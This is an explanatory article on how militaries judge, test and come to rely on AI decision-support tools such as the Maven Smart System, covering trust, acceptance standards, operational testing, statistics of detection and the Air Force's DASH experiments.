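# Trusted AI in military command: how armed forces test, accept and rely on AI systems

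## Military command and the AI systems it uses

Military command is an officer's authority over the forces below and the work of turning it into orders. Over the past decade, armed forces have brought artificial intelligence (AI) into that work. Software identifies vehicles in drone video, combines reports from many sensors on one map, suggests targets and drafts plans. Officers review the results before deciding what their troops will do. If they miss an error, it can end up in an order, and if they ignore good results, the software doesn't help them. Armed forces therefore want "trusted" AI, which may mean that the system works, that soldiers are willing to use it, or that some authority has approved it. A system can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

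### How information becomes an order

Military orders pass down the chain of command one level at a time, from a country's political leaders through its senior headquarters to the smallest unit. In the United States, the highest operational headquarters are the eleven combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function. Central Command, for instance, covers the Middle East, and Transportation Command moves people and supplies. Under the US Army's field manual *FM 3-0* (2022), planning normally starts when orders arrive from a higher headquarters. The commander and staff then keep revising the plan during the operation through "fragmentary orders", which change only part of an earlier order.

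A division commander answers for more than ten thousand soldiers and cannot read every report that concerns them, so the staff does this. Staff officers specialise in intelligence, operations, supply, law and other fields, and a chief of staff coordinates them. They make recommendations, and the commander decides. An older US Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, describes a planning sequence that is much the same today. The headquarters receives a mission and analyses it. The staff develops several courses of action (alternative plans), tests them on paper and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the order. The headquarters sends warning orders during planning so that units can start preparing. Under the US Army's *ADRP 6-0*, another older manual, commanders at every level also have a legal duty to make sure that their soldiers follow the law of war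 and the rules of engagement, which set out when and against whom they may use force.

In one example of a targeting decision, a division's drone films a truck under some trees at the edge of a village, and an image analyst thinks it is a rocket launcher. An intelligence officer compares the film with a radio intercept from the same place and a report of rockets fired the night before, and concludes that all three concern the same launcher. The targeting staff propose it as a target. The operations staff identify three options: shell it now, send an aircraft in forty minutes, or keep the drone overhead and follow the truck to its ammunition. For each option, they estimate the chance of success, the danger to the villagers and which other task would lose the aircraft or guns. A legal adviser gives an opinion. The commander, or an officer with the commander's delegated authority, chooses to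 shell it, and the order goes to an artillery battery.

A commander chooses among options that other people have already filtered, and most of the software is used in that filtering, well before the commander decides. By then, an analyst's "I think it is a launcher" may have become a symbol on a map that does not show the analyst's doubt.

### Where AI enters

Software can now do part of every step in the example. A computer-vision program trained on many labelled pictures marks the truck in the drone film and labels it, with a confidence score. Fusion software compares that detection with the intercept and the rocket report and shows one launcher on the map instead of three separate entries. It can err by merging two vehicles into one or counting the same vehicle twice. Other programs rank the launcher against everything else the division could attack that day and propose it as a target,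 match it with a battery in range, or draft courses of action for the staff to compare. Some machines also act, within limits that people set beforehand. For example, a drone may keep steering towards the truck after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

Most of the AI that military command uses is decision support. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses that term in its usual sense, for algorithms that calculate or suggest, and whose suggestions a human expert can accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. A drone that searches a valley and attacks whatever its software classifies as a launcher is an autonomous weapon, but one that stays on course toward a truck after its link fails is not, if its pilot chose the truck.

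In a headquarters, the difference depends on how much time and information the person has. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the US military its main decision-support platform, rejects the idea that AI picks the targets and describes targeting as a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). By his account, planning for 1,000 strikes in a day once took fifty people two weeks, and one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that reduces planning from about four hours of one person's work per strike to about fourteen seconds. These are a seller's figures, and other people's approval and legal review may come on top of the planning. Still, a planner with fourteen seconds per strike has time to reject a suggestion but hardly any time to investigate it.

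### The Maven Smart System

That platform is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon, the US defence department, launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in the huge volume of footage from its drones, aircraft and satellites. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, has said it was started because people who watch a screen for sixteen hours get tired and miss things.

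Stanley demonstrated the current system publicly in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the demonstration. The screen shows a map on which users switch data feeds on and off. When a user clicks on an object, it becomes a "detection" and enters a workflow, a queue of tasks that staff pass from one to the next. The system then offers courses of action, including the aircraft or weapon best suited to the target. Staff select one and send it on for action without leaving the program. One former senior defence official dismissed the video as an "extended Palantir commercial". The video shows how the work flows but not how often the detections are right.

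The Maven Smart System combines much more than video. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply status among its data, and the Marine Corps describes it as a system for "all Joint functions". In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Stanley says it replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

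Maven has spread fast. Palantir's contract of May 2024 was worth $480 million and at first covered five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, and by March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the units it covers. The Coast Guard added Maven to its plans in November (Harper, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026). User counts measure little beyond reach, because a supply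 clerk who looks up fuel stocks counts the same as an officer who proposes strikes.

The platform later gained language models, which are programs that read and write text. The first important one was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. The Pentagon used it through Maven to analyse intelligence, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command also used it to generate and prioritise targets in the Iran war. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply chain risk and began to remove its models. A federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon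 in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

By October the replacements included models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, as well as models that anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Users who build applications chose among them. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Neither man gave error rates. Maven's parts change separately, so a user who learned in spring where the language model tended to go wrong may have been working with a different model by autumn.

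Other countries have similar systems. According to Kahn and colleagues, Ukraine's Delta combines battlefield sensor data, lets users query it and offers algorithmic recommendations based on it.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on a system in the expectation that it will perform as needed. For example, a targeting officer trusts her software when she sends a drone away from a launcher because she expects the software to alert her if the launcher moves. Between soldiers, trust also includes loyalty and good faith. *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, defines trust in AI more narrowly, as expectations about the system's behaviour, without reference to intentions or morals.

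*Trustworthiness* means the properties of a system that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. A detector that finds nine in ten launchers under trees, with few false alarms, probably deserves an officer's trust in wooded country, even if no officer has heard of it. *Reliance* is how users act on the system's output, whether they follow it, check it or ignore it. An analyst who passes on the label "launcher" without viewing the film has relied on the software, even if he doubts it.

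*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how well a system performs in the current conditions. An officer with calibrated trust accepts a detector's results in clear weather but checks the film herself after snowfall, because the detector does worse in snow. A calibrated user trusts a system a great deal when it is very good at the task.

Kahn and colleagues divide *over-trust*, which psychologists call automation bias, into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. A battery that shells a farm lorry because the screen labels it a launcher makes an error of commission. A headquarters that leaves a treeline unwatched because the map shows nothing there makes an error of omission. *Under-trust*, or algorithm aversion, is the rejection of correct output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes,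 the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

According to the RUSI paper, military AI needs the trust of commanders, political leaders and the public as well as operators. Each group sees different evidence about a system, from the false alarms an operator deals with on a night shift to the briefing a minister receives.

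### Three kinds of acceptance

People at different levels also make different decisions about a system. *Formal acceptance* is the institution's decision that its forces may field the system. *Command authorisation* is a commander's decision on what a given unit may use it for in a given operation. *User acceptance* is the willingness of operators and staff to use it when the outcome matters. The word "adopted" often refers to all three, although any one can occur without the others.

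Commanders can start using an AI system before the institution has finished formally accepting it. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", a programme with stable funding and an office answerable for it, by the end of September. He wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. Several combatant commands were already using the system in real conflicts. They had some permission to do so, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the military's maps and imagery, had served as Maven's authorising official, the authority that accepts the security risk of running software on military networks. Palantir had also announced in 2024 that Maven was a program of record at that agency (DefenseScoop, 2026). Formal acceptance therefore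 has several parts, and "approval" may mean a network connection, a budget or a passed test. Accountability has been slow to follow. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in November, eight months after the memo, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed the Maven programme.

The Marine Corps message of October formally accepts the system on a large scale by entitling people to accounts, but having an account does not determine what a regiment may do with the system in a particular fight. A commander about to enter a city could allow use of the shared map but forbid use of the weapon recommendations.

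Operators may refuse to use an AI system that everyone above them has approved. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this haste undermines adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and they bypass it in the field. They offer this as a prediction and cite no count of bypassed systems, but the mechanism is plausible, since a commander cannot order staff officers to trust a system's output.

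Users can also want tools that the institution has ruled out. In September 2026, with the removal of Anthropic's models nearly complete, one US official told Vincent that he pays for Claude himself and does as much in twenty minutes on his home computer as in four hours on government systems. Another official requires his team to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him. His aim of forcing them to learn is reasonable, but the order makes their usage figures useless as evidence of user acceptance, because a subordinate who thinks the tool is worthless can still run the product through it once and hand in the original draft.

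## What counts as a trusted system, and who decides

The official who pays for Claude at home judges it by how much work it saves him. The Pentagon, which removed Claude from Maven, objected to the limits that Anthropic wanted to put on its use. Neither standard includes an error rate. If an armed force doesn't settle its standard before testing starts, people who want the system can later pick one that it meets. They can cite its popularity with soldiers if it did badly in the laboratory, or its perfect test results if nobody uses it.

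### Three definitions of trustworthy

In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (2025), Morgan Plummer describes three groups in the Pentagon that could define a trusted system and predicts what each would buy. Plummer, a former US Army officer and defence official, now works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Engineers and programme managers would define trustworthiness as laboratory proof that the system works and resists tampering, such as an enemy planting false examples in its training data. Plummer expects this to produce systems that are secure but brittle, or costly systems that are never fully fielded. Operators would define it by whether soldiers adopt the system, and would spend on interfaces, field trials and performance over bad networks. Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would ask for explainable output, human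 involvement in decisions and compatibility with allies' systems. Plummer grants that these aims are important, but thinks they do more to ensure that someone can be blamed than to win wars.

An organisation can pursue all three, but they compete, and Plummer expects the Pentagon to favour whichever is easiest to measure and defend in a programme review. He wants operators' trust to be decisive, and offers four questions to show that it can rest on more than a feeling. Does the system perform when the network is disrupted or slow? Does it reduce the user's mental load? Can soldiers connect it to the other systems in a command post without an engineering degree? When it fails, does it fail gracefully or catastrophically? He does not consider a system trustworthy if it gives wrong answers, even if it is certified.

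He asks Congress to create an "operator trust gate", which would make an assessment of operators' trust a formal milestone for any AI system entering production or deployment. He also wants the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to act as "trust arbiter", with authority to settle conflicts between the definitions and to hold programmes back.

That officer is badly placed to arbitrate because he or she would work for one of the parties. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the post from under the deputy secretary to under the research and engineering chief, whose office employs Plummer's engineers, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office. Plummer wants the post to report directly to the secretary and to give central direction on such conflicts, because he thinks nobody in the department is responsible for trust as a whole. GAO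 also recommended that the AI office define roles, responsibilities and a meeting frequency for the forum that is supposed to resolve such issues.

Pentagon leaders added another criterion in their January 2026 strategy. It ties "Responsible AI", the department's label for safe and trustworthy systems, to models whose suppliers set no usage policies that might limit lawful military use. Commanders have some reason to care about this, because a supplier's restriction could interfere with a task during an operation, but licence terms don't show how often a model is wrong.

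### Should operators decide?

None of Plummer's questions is directly about whether the output is correct. The question about bad networks comes closest, if "perform" includes accuracy. Otherwise, a program could run offline, save effort, connect easily and recover well from crashes, but still mistake farm lorries for rocket launchers.

Operators would soon notice some errors, as Plummer could reply, but they could be unaware of many others. Suppose a drone crew uses a vehicle classifier in an area with 200 launchers. In summer, the classifier finds 180 of them and raises 20 false alarms. In winter, it finds 120 of 200 and raises 30 false alarms. The crew checks every alert, so it sees the ten extra false alarms. It doesn't see the 60 additional launchers that the classifier missed, because no alert pointed to them, and only someone who knows where the launchers are can count the misses.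 The crew's opinion of the classifier might hardly change, even though the share of launchers missed rose from 10% to 40%.

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) discusses a real case that supports the worry, that of the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system with an automatic mode. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In both cases the operators could have examined the tracks and stopped the engagement in time, but they had been trained to trust the system rather than question it. If operators' trust had been the condition for acceptance, the Patriot would probably have passed. The engineers' tests also missed the problem. They included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths, while the war involved tens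 of thousands of friendly flights, many with features that the tests lacked.

Razin and Alexander, who work in US defence research and operational testing, argue that a force shouldn't try to maximise trust. Vendors gain from trust whether or not the product deserves it. If a product must be trusted before it is accepted, its vendor can improve the product or just the impression it makes, and improving the impression is often cheaper. Razin and Alexander cite research in which the appearance of transparency alone raised users' trust.

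Still, even a well-certified system has no effect if nobody uses it. Plummer recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field, and logistics software that failed once it reached an operational theatre. A classifier that finds 70 per cent of launchers and is always on will find about 70 in every hundred, while one that finds 90 per cent but is switched on for one patrol in ten will find about nine.

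Operators' refusals are also evidence about a system, though I don't think a refusal and an acceptance are equally informative. Razin and Alexander report that users don't come to trust a system if its performance is below a threshold of roughly 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the task. A crew that rejects a system may therefore have met a real failure, although it may also have given up on a good system after one bad night. Acceptance may only mean that the crew hasn't met the failures yet.

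Operators are better placed to veto a system than to certify one. Despite its title, Plummer's proposal comes close to this, since officials would weigh the trust assessment alongside cybersecurity and operational testing.

### Trust at several levels

A 2022 RUSI paper makes a similar point. It names five "trust points": the purpose the AI serves, the data that goes in, the way the system processes it, the output, and the organisation around the system. RUSI calls them multiplicative, so if trust in one is zero, overall trust is zero. For the purpose alone, a force needs the consent of society, the organisation and the individuals who will work with the system. Suppliers' staff can matter too, as when Google's employees forced the company out of a military contract in 2018.

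RUSI's rule multiplies five factors. This reflects how a failure in any one of them can block acceptance, but it doesn't work as a calculation. The paper gives no scale for the factors, and because the product rises with each one, blind faith in the data would count as an improvement, even though the paper warns against over-trust. The five factors are more useful as a list of places where acceptance can fail.

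People at different levels also need different evidence. Razin and Alexander note that a developer's tester has to be able to inspect the algorithm, while an operator has to know what the system is for and when to expect it to work. The public may care more about whether it is fair. An accuracy figure that satisfies one group may not satisfy another. In their example, a system that does something with 93 per cent accuracy is still unsuitable if the operator needs it to do something else.

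People sometimes trust a system because someone who knows more about it does. When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence. According to RUSI, it helped when the army made the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. The jump revealed almost nothing about the failure rate, since a machine that ruined one parachute in a hundred would pass such a test ninety-nine times out of a hundred. But it showed the paratroopers that someone who knew the machine would risk their life on it. RUSI expects this kind of trust to weaken as AI spreads to users who have never met its designers. Maven has more than 100,000 users, and most of them have probably never met the people who designed it.

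### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Nathan Wood argues that people should work with autonomous and opaque AI as handlers work with military dogs, and that becoming familiar with the system should be part of the job. A handler can't see into the dog's mind but has a feel for when it is likely to misbehave. On this view, trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency.

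Handlers would join while developers are still training the system. They would study the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system themselves. In the field, they would judge whether the law of war permits its use in each situation, halt a strike if it doesn't, and bear responsibility for the result. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. This partly answers the objection to Plummer's standard, because handlers would have seen the system fail before they became willing to use it.

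Familiarity can mislead, however. Wood observes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes that the psychologist is sometimes better at predicting what the animal will do. He also notes where the analogy between animals and AI fails. A networked AI can spread one mistake across many machines. A program's error may reveal a fault in every copy, while a dog's is usually limited to that occasion. Bad training data or enemy jamming can cause failures unlike those of a frightened animal. Handlers may also grow too attached to a machine. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

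Wood calls the model a sketch and reports no trial of it. Applying it to command software raises two further problems. A dog handler keeps the same dog, whereas Maven's language models changed within months. Handlers also need to find out when the system was wrong, which a dog handler often does within minutes, but a planner may never learn whether the rejected plan would have worked.

### Reliability and fit

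*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) starts from that difficulty. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs research at the US Army War College, argues that reliability is the right standard only for some questions. He calls a system reliable if validation has shown that it gives accurate, robust and repeatable results under its expected conditions of use. This standard works for a classifier because, if it labels something a tank, someone can in principle check the label, and engineers can retrain the classifier if the label is wrong.

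A plan cannot be checked this way in advance, and perhaps not afterwards either, because the best available plan may still fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation may succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. He counts the enemy's intent and future courses of action as mysteries. He also worries that people watch a system less closely when it is reliable.

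The two are harder to separate than this suggests. Classifiers are reliable only within limits, and *AI for Military Decision Making*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. An analyst who reviews the film can only compare their own judgement with the classifier's, and a good decoy can fool both.

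Plans contain many puzzles with definite answers, such as whether a bridge can carry a tank. Forecasts can be checked too, if there are enough of them. When a system gives a 70 per cent chance of attack on a hundred occasions, about seventy attacks should follow. But a hundred comparable occasions are hard to find because, as RUSI points out, contact with an enemy is sporadic and seemingly similar situations differ in many ways. The commander's response can also change the outcome. If the system predicts an attack on a ridge and the commander reinforces it, the enemy may stay away, making a useful forecast look false. Although an enemy commander usually does intend something, Pfaff is right that reliability scores are little help in judging forecasts of intent, mainly because the evidence is scarce and the forecast itself can alter the outcome.

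In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) proposes *fit* as an alternative. A system has fit if its people, software and data together suit their environment well enough to support good decisions. Pfaff divides fit into three tests.

*Representation* concerns the picture that the system gives its users. It should be accurate, at a useful level of detail and open about uncertainty, and producing it shouldn't require radio signals so strong that the enemy finds the headquarters. For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the system finds):

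F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The classifier above has precision and recall of 0.9 in summer, so its F1 is 0.90. In winter, its precision is 0.8 and its recall 0.6, and F1 falls to 0.69. F1 therefore reflects a decline that the crew could miss. But it gives precision and recall equal weight, and a commander about to shell a position beside a village would weight them differently.

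*Inference* concerns the explanations that staff and software reach together. In Pfaff's example, some vehicles are unusually far apart. Dispersed vehicles are harder to detect, so these may have been spread out to avoid detection. This is abduction, or reasoning to the most plausible explanation, and it can be wrong even when every observation is right. To test such an explanation, staff would list rival hypotheses, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. They would also check each against existing knowledge and ask whether it is strong enough to meet the commander's threshold for action.

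*Adaptation* covers whether the output led to good decisions, and whether people and software revise their assessment of the situation when events contradict it. Staff would rescore all the measures in each decision cycle and track how the scores change.

### Measuring fit before fielding

Pfaff concedes that nobody can fully determine fit before execution, but says a force needs only a fit that is good enough, meaning better than its competitors'. That is a reasonable aim in war but a hard standard to apply when buying a system, because the buyer seldom knows how well the enemy's system fits.

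Testers can measure some of a system's performance in advance. They can count missed vehicles, record radio emissions and compare the system's stated confidence with its results. Inference is harder to test, but an exercise can help. The officer playing the enemy could write down the real plan and seal it, and testers could later compare it with what the staff and software inferred. Old battles are less suitable for testing a language model, which may have read how they ended. To test adaptation, the exercise director could change the situation halfway through and time how long the staff take to abandon the old explanation. None of these tests shows how the system would cope with a real enemy who is trying to deceive it.

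Who does the scoring also matters, because several of Pfaff's measures depend on what commanders and staff consider plausible or effective, and he argues that AI systems shape what those people notice and believe. If the software leaves out contrary evidence, the staff may score its explanation highly because of that omission. Measuring fit would then again amount to measuring operators' trust. Using scorers from outside the headquarters, with access to what the software omitted, would reduce the problem.

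Evaluators would need good records. Pfaff cites an evaluation of the Commander Support Environment, an earlier set of planning tools, in which researchers found that criteria for a good decision were of little use without the context and reasons behind the decision. If a staff records its reasons before the outcome is known, evaluators can judge those reasons as well as the outcome, which may be partly due to luck.

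### A vehicle classifier and a plan generator

Suppose a division is considering two programs. One is the classifier already described, which runs on equipment beside the drone crew. The division decided beforehand that the classifier must find at least 85 per cent of launchers. The other is a language model in a distant data centre that drafts courses of action for a river crossing. It calculates routes and fuel, and estimates a 70 per cent chance that the enemy's reserve will move to the northern bridge. Its arithmetic has passed every check, and the planners like it because it saves them an evening's work.

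| Standard | Vehicle classifier | Plan generator |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assurance | Passes in summer, fails in winter | Passes on routes and fuel; no result on the enemy forecast |
| Operators' willingness | Passes in both seasons | Passes |
| Plummer's four questions | Doubtful in winter, because it misses launchers without any warning | Fails when the link to the data centre drops |
| Officials' accountability | Passes if the film, the label and the approving officer are on record | Passes on paper, but the model's stated reasons may not explain its output |
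| RUSI's trust points | Winter output is the weak point | The forecast is the weak point |
| Pfaff's fit | Good representation in summer, poor in winter | Representation testable, inference provisional, adaptation unknown |
| Wood's handlers | Passes if the crew has seen it fail in snow | Fails if the supplier changes the model or the staff rarely learn the outcome |

The crew, engineers and lawyers reach different verdicts on the classifier's winter performance because they look for different errors. The crew counts false alarms, the engineers also count missed launchers, and the lawyers check whether a named person approved the result. All three can be honest and competent and still disagree. Here the engineers' verdict should prevail because they have information the others lack.

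Nobody has that information about the plan generator. The engineers can't grade the forecast, and one crossing won't show whether it was sound. Even if the reserve goes to the southern bridge, the forecast may have been sound, since it allowed a 30 per cent chance that the reserve would not go north. The planners' approval mostly reflects the time they save. The accountability record is also weak, because an explanation is, as RUSI puts it, "a story about a decision" and need not be true.

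The division can accept each program for some uses and not others. It could use the classifier in summer and have analysts watch the full film in winter. It could let the plan generator work out routes and fuel, which staff can check, and treat its forecast as one more opinion for the intelligence officer to challenge. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the US Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours a similar restriction. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says that when the use is narrow, operators still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can check the AI's work.

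## Testing whether the system works in operational conditions

Even a program with a narrow use has to work where soldiers will depend on it. In developmental testing, engineers check in laboratories and on ranges whether the system meets its specification. Operational testing comes later, when people like the future users try the system in conditions like those they will face in war. The vehicle classifier could pass all the engineers' tests on summer film and still fail when a drone crew uses it in snow.

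### The American procedure

The US Department of Defense published a procedure for testing AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual supplements *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational tests of the systems that the department buys. Both took effect on 9 December 2024. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, two guidebooks for the developmental stage followed in 2025, one in January on software that developers update continually and one in February on AI-enabled systems.

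Much of the manual is about data. A classifier can do well on a test simply because the test pictures were in its training data, so the manual calls for four separate collections. Developers train the model on one and tune it with another. They share a third with the testers so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers alone hold the fourth, which must have no items in common with the others and must resemble real operations, including conditions that are new to the model. For the classifier, that might mean film of a different valley, in fog, with a burnt-out bus among the trucks.

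Testers also need access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the manual makes the programme manager responsible for getting it. The manager should do this before signing the contract, because a supplier has little reason to grant access after the sale.

The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War (called the Department of Defense until late 2025) listed it without changes in its official *DoW Issuances*. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. This leaves a large gap, because the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. Maven's language models are generative AI, so testers have no AI-specific procedure for them, although the general instruction still applies to systems that contain such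 models. Under the manual, testers are still supposed to plan for hallucinations, or invented content, even though these are mainly a fault of the models it excludes.

### A claim that can fail

Testing a classifier and testing a language model both start with a claim that could turn out to be false. "Supports the targeting staff" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "finds at least 85 per cent of launchers within two minutes, in summer and winter, on the crew's own equipment, against an enemy who uses nets and decoys". A claim this specific also sets the *conditions of use*, meaning the tasks, places, data, users and opposition for which the test will provide evidence.

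The claim should cover the mission as well as the model. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers compare what the model can do with what the operation requires, and examine the consequences of its errors. If the classifier reports a launcher ten minutes after it has driven away, a laboratory may count the detection as correct, even though the report came too late for the artillery battery to use.

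Next, the testers choose measures and set a pass mark for each, before anyone sees a result. The manual names accuracy, precision and recall, but leaves the required values to each programme. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, can mislead badly when targets are rare. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The classifier detects 90 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other vehicles:

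True alerts: 0.90 × 20 = 18

False alerts: 0.05 × 980 = 49

Share of alerts that are right: 18 ÷ (18 + 49) = 27%

Nearly three in four of the classifier's alerts are for harmless vehicles, yet it classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of about 95 per cent. A program that never raised an alert would be 98 per cent accurate.

Testers can hide this problem unintentionally. Suppose half the vehicles in their test set are launchers, because the project deliberately collected pictures of launchers. Per 1,000 vehicles, the same classifier now gives 450 true alerts and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alerts are right. In the real valley, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 1.8 per cent for even half its alerts to be right.

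Whether 27 per cent is good enough depends on how staff use the alerts. An analyst with an hour to spare can look at 67 clips and discard 49 of them, which is much better than watching all 1,000, but a planner with fourteen seconds per strike doesn't have time to check the clips.

### Comparison with an unaided staff

Testers also need to know how well the staff do without the software. A classifier that finds 80 per cent of launchers misses the division's pass mark of 85 per cent, but it could still be a large improvement if analysts working alone find only 60 per cent. If they already find 90 per cent, the division might be paying for software that makes its results worse.

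A fair comparison randomly assigns staff to work with or without the software, and gives both groups similar problems and equal time. If every team works under both conditions, half should start with the software, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The test should measure how well officers perform with the software, because they may reject its good advice or accept its bad advice. Comparing the software alone with people alone is cheaper but misses these errors.

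### Soldiers, jamming and decoys

The Department of Defense instruction requires trained operators to use a version of the system that represents what units will receive. Test conditions must include extreme environments, the threats the force expects during the system's life, and the other systems and forces that must work with it. Planners must also allow for cyberattack and a contested electromagnetic spectrum, in which an enemy jams radio links.

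In the division's test, soldiers from ordinary drone crews would operate the classifier, with none of the supplier's engineers in the tent. Partway through, the testers would cut the data link without warning, restore it at a tenth of its normal speed, and then send forty-minute-old reports to the map. They would record whether the crew noticed that the map was out of date.

Another team would play the enemy and try to fool the classifier. The manual requires survivability tests to include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which an attacker deceives the model in use. Simple forms of evasion include covering a launcher with a net and placing a wooden decoy launcher beside a road. The enemy team should be free to change its methods when one fails, as a real enemy would.

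Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to stage, so the manual combines live trials with simulation. A simulator can produce a thousand snowstorms in a night, but they may all lack some feature of real snow that confuses the classifier. Testers therefore have to check the simulator against the real world before they rely on its results.

The test also covers the operators. According to the manual, testers should evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Testers can measure this by planting a fault and timing how long the crew takes to catch it. A trust questionnaire can supplement this measurement but can't replace it.

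### How many trials are enough

Suppose the supplier says that the classifier will freeze in fewer than 1 per cent of missions. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of *n* missions in a row without a freeze would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower, the testers need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The testers therefore need 299 missions without a freeze, or 473 if they plan a test that allows one. Thirty missions without a freeze would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

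The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames of one truck on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause it in the next. Missions over the same valley in the same week have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Testers need about ten independent, failure-free trials every day to show that a language model's failure rate is below 1 per cent within the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. This is easy if a computer can mark the answers, but hardly possible if each trial occupies a whole staff for an afternoon.

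Testers should report a range with every score and a separate score for each condition. A combined score of 75 per cent for the classifier would hide the gap between 90 per cent in summer and 60 per cent in winter.

The official responsible can then accept the system, accept it for some conditions, send it back for repair or reject it. Despite its winter result, the classifier might be worth using if unaided analysts do worse in snow. The instruction tells planners to leave time for repairs and for checking that they worked, but that time is easy to lose once someone has announced a fielding date.

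### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force compared human planners with software in three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first, in April, companies and military developers spent two weeks building small programs for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports the Air Force's claim that the software made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

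The second experiment, in July, was limited to choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six company teams and one military team first watched crews work without AI, then built tools to help them. In the final demonstrations, the organisers measured speed, quantity and quality for people working alone and for people using the tools, which is the right comparison for a decision-support system. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports initial results in which the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy on par with human performance.

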